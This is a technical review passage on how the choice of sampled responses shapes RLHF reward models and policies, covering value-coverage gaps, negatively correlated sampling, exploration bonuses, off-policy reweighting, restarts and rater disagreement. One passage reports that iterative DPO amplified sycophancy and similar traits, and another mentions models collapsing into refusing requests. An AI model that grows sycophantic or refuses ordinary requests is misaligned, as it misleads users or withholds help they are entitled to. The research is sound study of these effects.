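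The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. Three of the answers were hand-picked, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

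The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each. A judge based on GPT-4o placed each answer on the scales by comparing it with the balanced one. On the hand-picked answers, its placements matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. People in every country varied widely on both scales, but nearly all the models' scores in English were on the secular-rational and self-expression sides.

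The models' answers in English matched 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. They excluded choices of the default Llama answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States, 35% in India and 45% to 53% in the other three countries.

That answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so leaving it out probably makes people look less like the models than they are. When the researchers put these choices back in, the human scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people still scored on the survival side. The split between traditional and secular-rational preferences stayed balanced.

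The language of the prompt also affected the answers. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way as those in English, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival-oriented ones.

Training depends on what a set of four sampled answers contains, because raters usually see no more than four at once. Zhang and colleagues report that 60–80% of sets had no traditional or no survival-oriented answer. Their averages across models differ slightly from this figure. On average, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one, so 85% lacked the first and 70% lacked the second.

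If all prompts were alike, these averages would mean a model gives traditional answers about 4% of the time and survival-oriented answers about 8.5%. Such answers are uncommon, but ordinary sampling would readily produce them, unlike a response with a probability of 0.0001.

Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, did not consistently increase coverage at settings up to 1, the highest tested. More random wording can still express the same values.

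The study measures a gap at one point in time and does not follow any model through rounds of training. It therefore cannot show whether preference training caused the gap, or whether further rounds would widen or close it.

### Asking for different answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models can express the missing values but do not do so by default. They propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They use a single prompt to ask one model for four responses that "represent diverse values". The model writes the responses one after another, so each can differ from those before it.

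In one test prompt, a user was procrastinating and wanted to chat. GPT-4o's four independent answers all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the negatively correlated set, one answer welcomed the chat, another suggested five minutes of work first, and another said life isn't all about productivity.

The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither value. If all prompts were alike, independent sampling would need about 23 answers per set to reach the same coverage of traditional values and about nine for survival values. It would need more if some prompts hardly ever produced such answers.

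The request for diversity must have made traditional answers more common overall, because spreading the same answers more evenly across sets cannot account for the whole rise. With four answers per set, at least 15% of all answers must be traditional for 60% of sets to contain one. Under independent sampling, the share was at most 15%, and probably much lower. Strictly speaking, sampling with the diversity request is off-policy, because the answers come from the same network but in response to a different prompt.

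The researchers then tested whether a model could learn each of the four values from such sets. They took about 5,500 training prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and prepared three versions of the data. One had independent answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. In each version, the judge chose the answer closest to a given value.

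They trained models with four methods. Prompt steering puts ten examples of preferred answers into the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other two methods, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), started from the fine-tuned model. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each prompt and learns from the judge's scores.

The table shows how often the judge found the trained 70-billion-parameter model closer to the value than the original model, so 50% means training made no difference.

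| Method | Traditional: one model | Traditional: 21 models | Traditional: negatively correlated | Survival: one model | Survival: 21 models | Survival: negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
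| GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

Drawing responses from 21 models helped little, because they all tended to give the same kinds of answer. Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of 32 settings across both model sizes and all four values. The exception was using prompts to steer the eight-billion-parameter model towards survival values. The gains were smaller for secular-rational values, where supervised fine-tuning reached only 55–57%.

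The GRPO runs are the most informative about on-policy sampling, because the judge scored fresh answers from the current policy. Many of these runs are hard to compare because the researchers used a stronger KL penalty where models had collapsed into refusing requests. For traditional values, however, the penalty was the same with both sets of Llama answers, and the smaller model reached 51.2% with independent answers and 82.7% with negatively correlated ones.

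A likely reason is that fine-tuning on the negatively correlated answers had already taught the model to give traditional answers sometimes, so the judge had some to reward. Without this fine-tuning, fresh samples and a consistent judge were not enough.

The judge looked only at values, so these win rates do not measure whether the new answers were as helpful as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that tests on two scales are weaker evidence for the remedy than for the problem.

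They used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose from three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated.

### Exploration bonuses

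Negatively correlated sampling works when a model can produce the missing answers on request. An *exploration bonus* instead changes the training objective to reward the policy for responses whose score is uncertain. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that the bonus makes the learner overestimate uncertain rewards, so the policy tries those responses more often.

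If the response is good, the policy has found something worth keeping. If it is bad, raters mark it down and the estimate improves.

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, adds one term to DPO. In each round, it compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy and adds the result to the data. The next policy minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i \ln\pi(\tilde y_i)\;-\;\sum\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right),$$

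where $\tilde y_i$ is the response the reference policy supplied in round $i$, $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the winner and loser of each comparison, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first sum lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically gives. The DPO loss discourages moving that probability to responses that have already lost comparisons, so much of it can go to responses that raters have not yet seen. Offline DPO can make the same shift by accident, as the first section described, but raters never check the result. With XPO, raters see the new responses in the next round.

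Xie and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover all the policies under consideration, not on how well the reference policy covers the best policy. In their two-response example, the ratio that measures this coverage is at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference policy gives the better response.

The bound still includes a factor of $e^{4R}$, which is about 160,000 when the range of the rewards, $R$, is 3. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Foster and colleagues proved that methods that explore only through a sequence of trained policies, as XPO does, cannot guarantee both modest amounts of feedback and a reasonable running time.

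Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds, with a preference model supplying the labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0, XPO scored 29.4% and the same training without the bonus scored 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. XPO was slightly behind on both after the first round. The researchers warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be due to chance.

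Later work also found little benefit from XPO on ordinary chat prompts. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, compared several bonuses using two base models. XPO's win rate was 1.3 points higher than plain iterative DPO's with one model and 0.7 points lower with the other.

They also found a flaw in the theory behind earlier bonuses, which favour reward models that make the best achievable penalised score high. Adding the same constant to every response's score raises this bonus without changing the policy, so with a KL penalty the bonus does nothing to encourage exploration. The methods researchers use in practice, including XPO, have modified bonuses that avoid the problem.

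Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that lower the probability of responses the reference policy gives, but only when those responses lost their comparisons. On chat prompts, three versions beat plain DPO by 1.2 to 2.6 points. The variety of the sampled text, measured by the share of distinct word sequences, barely changed.

Their test on mathematics problems is more relevant to missing responses. They removed about 5,000 problems that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. They then measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a test problem was correct. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the rate was 57.8% with DPO and between 64.6% and 65.8% with the bonuses. On the 2025 AIME, another competition, it was 23.2% with DPO and between 28.2% and 29.5% with the bonuses.

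These gains are larger than those on chat prompts, as one would expect if bonuses help most when good responses are rare. But the filter was loose, because a model that solves a problem half the time will still fail it twice in a row 25% of the time. Some of the remaining problems were therefore not especially hard for the model. In addition, a program checked the answers, which is easier than getting reliable preferences from people.

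### What exploration costs

Most responses that a policy rarely gives are bad, so a bonus for giving them makes raters spend some of their time on poor answers. Too large a bonus can also make the policy worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, this happened when the bonus was more than a hundredth of the size of the main loss. Performance held steady between a hundredth and a millionth, and smaller bonuses had no effect.

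A strong enough KL penalty may make an exploration bonus unnecessary. Wu and colleagues proved that sampling from the current best guess is efficient without a bonus, and in their simulations it did about as well as methods that explore deliberately. But their bound includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.02$, so the guarantee is useless when the penalty is that weak.

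A badly designed bonus can create a coverage gap. Li and Yan analyse VPO, a method that draws both responses in each pair from the current policy and rewards uncertainty relative to a fixed policy. Their example has one good response and two bad ones, all equally likely at the start, and a fixed policy that mostly gives the good one.

The good response starts with a third of the probability, so the first pair misses it 44% of the time. The learner is then uncertain how the two bad responses compare with the good one, so the bonus favours both of them and drives the good response out of the data. The policy keeps producing bad responses, and comparing them with each other doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far from optimal for about 11,000 rounds.

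XPO avoids this by drawing the second response from the reference policy, but that can waste comparisons in another way. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives the same poor response, and two rare responses score 10 and 8 points higher on the Bradley–Terry scale. They beat the poor response 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so raters would need thousands of comparisons to tell which of the two is better. If raters compared the two directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

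Li and Yan address this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that both responses improve as the policy does, and by measuring uncertainty relative to the current policy. They prove that the total shortfall no longer grows exponentially with any of the problem's parameters. However, the bound still grows at least as fast as the square of the number of possible responses, so it is of little use for a language model unless the reward model can generalize from the responses compared to similar ones.

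## What off-policy data, retained data and restarts change

If the current policy rarely gives a good response, developers may be able to get one from a different model, a human writer or comparisons from earlier rounds. They can also restart the policy from its original state in every round so that it does not carry earlier mistakes forward.

### When the source of the responses matters

With unlimited comparisons, the source of the comparisons makes no difference if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model can represent the true scores, and every response has some chance of being compared. Under these conditions, the true scores minimise the training loss for any source. With limited data, the source affects how quickly the learned scores become accurate.

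When a reward model cannot represent the true scores, its best fit depends on which pairs the developers sample. The reward model in the earlier example multiplies an answer's length by a single weight. Short, medium and long answers have lengths 1, 2 and 4 and true scores 1, 2 and 1, this time on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the policy gives almost only short and medium answers, the best weight is close to 1, because medium answers score one point higher and are one unit longer. If it gives almost only medium and long answers, the best weight is close to −0.5, because long answers score one point lower and are two units longer. More comparisons make each estimate more precise but do not bring the two estimates together.

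Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the problem in general terms. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that supplied the comparisons and $\pi_i$ the policy after some training. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average loss, on pairs from $\pi_i$, of a reward model with parameters $\theta$. Unlimited comparisons from $\pi_1$ lead to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_1$. The developers now need the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_i$, and by definition

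$$L_i(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ L_i(\theta^*).$$

More data from $\pi_1$ cannot close this gap, because $\theta^\circ$ is already the result of unlimited data. In the length example, once the policy has moved to medium and long answers, the old weight of 1 has an average loss of 1.59 per pair, compared with 0.58 for a weight of −0.5. The policy also trains on the old scores, so Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training.

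As in the earlier version of the example, a reward model fitted to the current policy can be wrong about responses the policy no longer produces. A weight of −0.5 correctly ranks medium answers above long ones, but it wrongly ranks short answers highest.

### Reweighting the comparisons already collected

New comparisons from the current policy would give $\theta^*$, but they cost money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones and give each a weight,

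$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_+\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_i(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_-\mid x)},$$

where $y_+$ is the winner and $y_-$ the loser. This is the probability that the current policy would produce the pair, divided by the probability that the old one would. Raters' preferences do not depend on which policy wrote the responses, so the chance of the recorded verdict cancels out. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the reward model that new labels would have given.

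Reweighting old comparisons to match a new policy can require a great many of them. Suppose the old policy gave short answers 49% of the time, medium ones 50% and long ones 1%, while the new policy gives medium and long answers equally often. A pair with one medium and one long answer gets a weight of 50, and any pair with a short answer gets a weight of zero. Only about one in 100 old pairs compares medium with long. With 100 comparisons, the new reward model would therefore depend on roughly one judgment, which has a 27% chance of being wrong.

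Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, developers need about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Weights can become very large for text. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the ratio for that response is about 17,000, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 300 million.

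To control the noise, the researchers limited large weights and raised them to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. The exponent alone turns a weight of 300 million into 1.02. This removes most of the correction, although pairs that are extremely improbable under the new policy can still lose noticeable weight.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on a chatbot task with shortened answers. They used an eight-billion-parameter gold reward model to supply the labels and evaluate the results. The table shows how often this model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

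| Task and policy | DPO | Standard RLHF | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

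The gains on summaries are large, but most of them probably came from changing the reference policy for the KL penalty rather than from the weights. At each correction, the method also makes the latest policy the new reference. In a separate run with the smallest model, changing only the reference raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one corrected reward model raised it to 68.6%, and adding a second raised it to 71.7%. These are single runs, and a difference of one point means little because in another set of runs the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no consistent trend, as the flattening power changed.

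A toy experiment gives clearer support for the weights because it used them without flattening. Each response was a pair of numbers, and the reward model had only four hidden units. The policy trained with corrected reward models came close to the best possible response in three stages, while standard training levelled off early.

Reweighting has a drawback for coverage gaps because it gives less weight to old comparisons involving responses that have become rare. After losing three of its first four comparisons, the rare response C fell from a 2% share to 0.7%, so an old pair that compares C with another response would get a weight of about 0.34. In a reward model that has to compromise between kinds of response, the evidence about C would then count for about a third of what it did before. Reweighting does help with responses that have become common, but it can't help with any response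 that is missing from the old comparisons.

### Keeping the old comparisons

Developers who collect new labels each round must decide what to do with the old ones. Wolf and colleagues compared three options in the simulations described earlier. In each round, the gold reward model labelled fresh pairs for 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on only the latest pairs, on all pairs so far, or on a mixture of pairs from all rounds no larger than one round's data.

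The advantage of keeping all pairs was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, however, the reward model trained on all pairs had four times as much data as the others. The fixed-size mixture was only slightly better than the latest pairs alone, so most of the advantage probably came from the number of comparisons rather than their age. A developer who has to discard some pairs to save computation loses little by discarding the old ones, at least on average quality.

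Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data, averaging either their scores or their parameters. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither method did better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores worked almost as well as keeping all the data by the fourth round. Comparing average scores can understate the overoptimisation that remains. In every round, the distribution of the reward model's scores again diverged from that of the gold scores once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

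Keeping old data makes an early mistake about a rare response last longer, but it also lets scattered evidence build up until it corrects the mistake. Suppose the policy restarts from its original state each round, and C has won one of its first four comparisons. If the developers keep only the latest data and the next 100 pairs include no useful comparisons of C, the reward model may treat C as average, and C returns to its original 2%. If they keep everything, the one win and three losses remain, and C stays at 0.7%. About 1.3 of every 100 new pairs are then useful for judging C, so ten such rounds would add about 13 useful pairs. C would win nine or ten of these on average, enough to put it back in front.

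### Restarting the policy

In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, restarting each round of policy training from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds even though the reward model kept receiving fresh labels. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety that left the policy with few options.

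In another experiment, each round started partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. Average quality rose steadily, but the worst-affected runs still did not recover. Restarting also discards what the policy has learned and limits how far it can move in one round.

Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, continued from the latest policy at every stage and did better than standard training. The strength of the KL penalty may explain the difference. Wolf and colleagues set it to 0.0001, which lets a policy drift very far in one round, while Ackermann and colleagues set it to 0.05. The reward scales may differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Continuing from a checkpoint is much safer if the policy has not already overoptimised.

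Label noise also makes further rounds of training riskier. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports three rounds of DPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with the previous round's policy as the reference. With clean labels, the win rate against the starting model rose from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%. With 10% of the labels reversed at random, the win rate rose from 56.8% to 61.5% and then fell to 59.7%. Reversals at this rate do not change which response wins most often, so with unlimited data the ranking would have stayed the same.

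Fu and Xue then used a weighted average of the current and earlier policies' parameters as the reference. The third-round win rate rose to 68.4% with noisy labels and 70.8% with clean ones. The gain was also large with clean labels, so the averaged reference must do more than limit the damage from noise.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested self-reinforcement more directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a bleak view of human nature, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points out of 100 above its score in the first model with the trait.

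Imitation rarely produced amplification. When models learned from documents written by their predecessors and restarted from the initial model each time, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs. For models that imitated chat answers, the researchers repeated settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the same first model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained that model too. Models that showed amplification also tended to become incoherent, and some answered almost entirely in emojis.

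With DPO, by contrast, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew strongly across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous model. The bleak view of human nature grew moderately, and general misalignment hardly grew. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the increase ended after the second cycle.

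These runs involved no rater. The preferred response always came from the latest model and the rejected one from an earlier model, usually the initial one. Every cycle therefore rewarded whatever distinguished the newer model, and continuing to train that model let the changes accumulate. If each cycle doubles the odds of a trait, five continued cycles multiply them by 32, while restarting each time gives only one doubling. In a smaller test, the researchers continued training the previous model on its own documents, without preference labels, and found no amplification. Amplification seems to depend on the combination of one-sided labels and continued training.

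The result is a warning for developers whose users reliably favour some trait, such as agreement, but it does not demonstrate a coverage gap, because responses with the trait were in every comparison and raters who disliked it could have marked it down. In one set of runs, the trait grew while the model's choice of next words became more varied, so a measure of variety would not have revealed the growth. The experiments were small, with 40 to 160 new pairs per cycle in most DPO runs and 12 test questions per trait. Restarting the policy and resetting the reference happened together, so the experiments do not show which stopped the growth.

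A one-sided label can be useful if newer responses really are better. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model on pairs of old and new responses, always labelling the new one as preferred. They removed pairs in which the current reward model scored the old response much higher. After two policy updates, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO. Its answers also became longer on both benchmarks, which could be an early sign of the drift that Roe and colleagues describe, but two updates are too few to tell. The filter also depends on the old reward model's scores, so it is likely to remove a good new response that the model scores far too low.

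### Mixing in responses from other models

Restarts and old comparisons cannot make C more common than it was under the original policy, but another source might. For example, a second model might give C 30% of the time. If both responses in each pair came from that model, 42 of every 100 pairs would compare C with something else, against about four when both come from the policy. With one response from each source, 31 would. If ten of every 100 pairs came entirely from the second model and the rest from the policy, the number comparing C with something else would nearly double, from 3.9 to 7.7.

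Developers usually do not know which model gives the missing responses. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* suggests choosing by overall quality. It proves that a policy which comes close to the best one on the penalised objective must also cover it well, provided that the policy keeps within the limits the penalty sets. The average ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the other policy's is at most

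$$1+\kappa\,\frac{\Delta}{\beta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the other policy's shortfall and $\kappa$ grows roughly as $e^{2R/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and $R$. With $R=1$, $\beta=1$ and a shortfall of 0.1, the bound is about 1.9, which is excellent coverage. At $\beta=0.1$ it is nearly 500 million. A good model is therefore a safe source of responses under a strong penalty, but under a weak one it may still omit what the best policy would say.

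Off-policy responses may differ greatly from those the policy would give. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy responses on 2,000 prompts. All the starting policies tested tended to assign higher probability to their own responses than to those from other models. If raters compare responses that the policy would never give, the reward model may learn little about how to rank the responses the policy is likely to give.

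Razin and colleagues measured this trade-off by training five reward models. They varied the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Responses to the other prompts came from other models in the UltraFeedback dataset. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs.

| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
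|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Replacing a quarter of the on-policy pairs with off-policy ones lowered accuracy on the policy's own responses by 0.4 points and raised it on other models' responses by 10.2. Going from a quarter on-policy pairs to none lowered the first by 2.9 points and raised the second by only 0.8. A modest share of either kind of data brings most of its benefit. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. The accuracy figures are averages, so they may still hide errors on rare responses.

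Policies trained on such reward models show a similar pattern. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), researchers trained reward models for medical questions on pairs of responses from the policy (an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model), on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or on both sets. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs and judged the final policies. Win rates were 26.8% with on-policy pairs, 22.4% with Gemini's and 30.7% with both. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, adding Gemini's pairs made almost no difference (0.304 and 0.303). The researchers suspect that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that the judge liked. Even excellent responses from another model may therefore widen the range of comparisons without making the policy better at its task.

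Work on DPO gives less direct evidence because it measures the quality of the policy, not the accuracy of a reward model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found on-policy sampling most useful when the reference policy rarely gives the best responses. Later results vary with the policy and the task. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), pairs from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model worked better than on-policy pairs for a Mistral model that had received little training after pretraining, but worse for two models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

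In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) varied only the source of the preference pairs, keeping the method and the number of pairs fixed. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, on-policy pairs gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding. Off-policy pairs, which came from many different models, gave a win rate 2.9 points higher on creative writing and 3.3 points higher on personal recommendations. Each category is a small part of an 805-prompt benchmark, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. An off-policy advantage on open-ended requests is still plausible, because these requests have many good answers and one model's samples are likely to include only a few.

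Drawing equally from both sources gave the best overall results. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Starting model and dataset | Off-policy | On-policy | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

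How the sources are paired may matter too. *AIR* (2025) collected four responses from the Tulu model and four from other models for each instruction. Pairing a Tulu response with an outside one gave scores 1.4 points higher than using only outside pairs and 2.6 points higher than using only Tulu's own. But if outside responses nearly always win, the reward model can learn to recognise their style instead of their quality.

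Variety alone does not explain the benefit of mixing. When Li and Khashabi asked the Llama model itself for several different responses, the resulting policy's win rate was 21.4%, compared with 26.9% for ordinary sampling, and the responses had lower average rewards. Zhang and colleagues had much more success with a similar request, but they were teaching specific values and did not measure general quality.

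In a further test, Li and Khashabi kept only the 40% of off-policy pairs with the highest total reward and mixed them with an equal number of on-policy pairs, which improved the results again. This filter is risky for a developer trying to close a coverage gap, because if the reward model underrates C, it will tend to discard the pairs that could correct the mistake. Raters would have to judge at least some of the low-scoring off-policy responses themselves.

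## What disagreement among raters changes

When raters disagree, the fitted scores can depend on which responses the developers sampled, even with unlimited comparisons and raters who each follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Suppose half of the raters put the best response 4 points above the middle one and the middle one 4 points above the worst, while the other half see no difference between the three. Overall, the best response beats the middle one 74% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst just as often. A Bradley–Terry model that matches those two figures predicts that the best will beat the worst 89% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of raters. A more flexible reward model would have fixed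 the earlier example with answer lengths, but it does not help here because no single score per response can match the raters' choices.

### Why one reward model ranks by Borda score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, most obviously the rater's identity. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which barely helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need it.

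They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's average chance of winning against the sampled opponents. Their proof assumes that developers sample all pairs equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that works for any sampling distribution.

As before, $\mu_j$ is response $j$'s share of the sampled responses and $P_{ij}$ is the share of raters who prefer $i$ to $j$, with $P_{ii}=\tfrac12$. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response, the fitted scores minimise

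$$-\sum_{i,j}\mu_i\mu_j P_{ij}\ln\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each $r_i$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}=\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The left side is the Borda score of response $i$. The right side is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher fitted score.

The Borda score depends on the opponents' shares, $\mu_j$, so a change in sampling can change the ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the result of training a reward model is independent of the sampling only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, He and colleagues had proved the same for DPO.

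### A ranking that reverses when a response disappears

Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. (This C is not the rare response C from the earlier examples.) Then A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C.

| Sampling shares of A, B and C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
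| 60%, 38% and 2% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A's lead over B is $0.1-0.5\mu_C$, so A ranks first whenever C's share is below 20%, regardless of how A and B divide the rest. A change in C's share can therefore change the ranking even if no rater changes their mind.

Losing C can do harm even though it is nobody's first choice, because comparisons with C are the only evidence that everyone finds B acceptable. All raters prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. Without C, the data contain only the comparison between A and B, which A wins.

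Ordinary training can remove enough of C to cause this reversal. The next table starts from equal shares, with a penalty strength of 1 and the original policy as the reference throughout. The example assumes that the developers know every preference exactly.

| Stage | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Leader in the next reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | B, by 0.31 points |
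| After round 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% | A, by 0.19 |
| After round 2 | 50% | 41% | 9% | A, by 0.23 |
| Long run | 48% | 40% | 12% | A, by 0.16 |

The first reward model scores B highest. Training on its scores reduces C to 11% of answers, and the second reward model then scores A highest. A developer who stopped after one round would release a policy that mostly answers with B, but with continued training the policy would answer with A more often than B. A stronger penalty prevents this reversal. At a strength of 3, C stays at about 24% and B stays first.

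Whether the new ranking is worse depends on how strongly raters feel, which the comparisons do not record. If the majority like B almost as much as A and the minority strongly dislike A, B is the better choice on average. If the majority strongly prefer A and the minority only mildly prefer B, A is better. Raters would rank A and B the same way in both cases.

Much smaller changes in sampling can matter when two responses are close. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size disagree about three responses. Increasing the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data that cover every response. But the Borda scores of those two differ by only about 0.001 before the change. Estimating a win rate with a standard error that small takes about 250,000 comparisons, so in practice noise would often determine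 the order.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for reversals in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each of the four answers. When the groups were sampled equally, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. A moderate change in the sampling shares put a different answer first. The researchers selected this question for the example, and survey options are much simpler than a chatbot's responses, so the result does not show how often reversals occur in training.

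Near-duplicates can have the same effect as a change in sampling. If developers sample equally from four paraphrases of A, one version of B and one of C, C's share is 17% and A ranks first. With only one version of A, B ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents, so that paraphrases share one weight. Someone must still decide which responses count as similar, and a response that never appears in the sample gets no weight.

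### How much average satisfaction can a policy lose?

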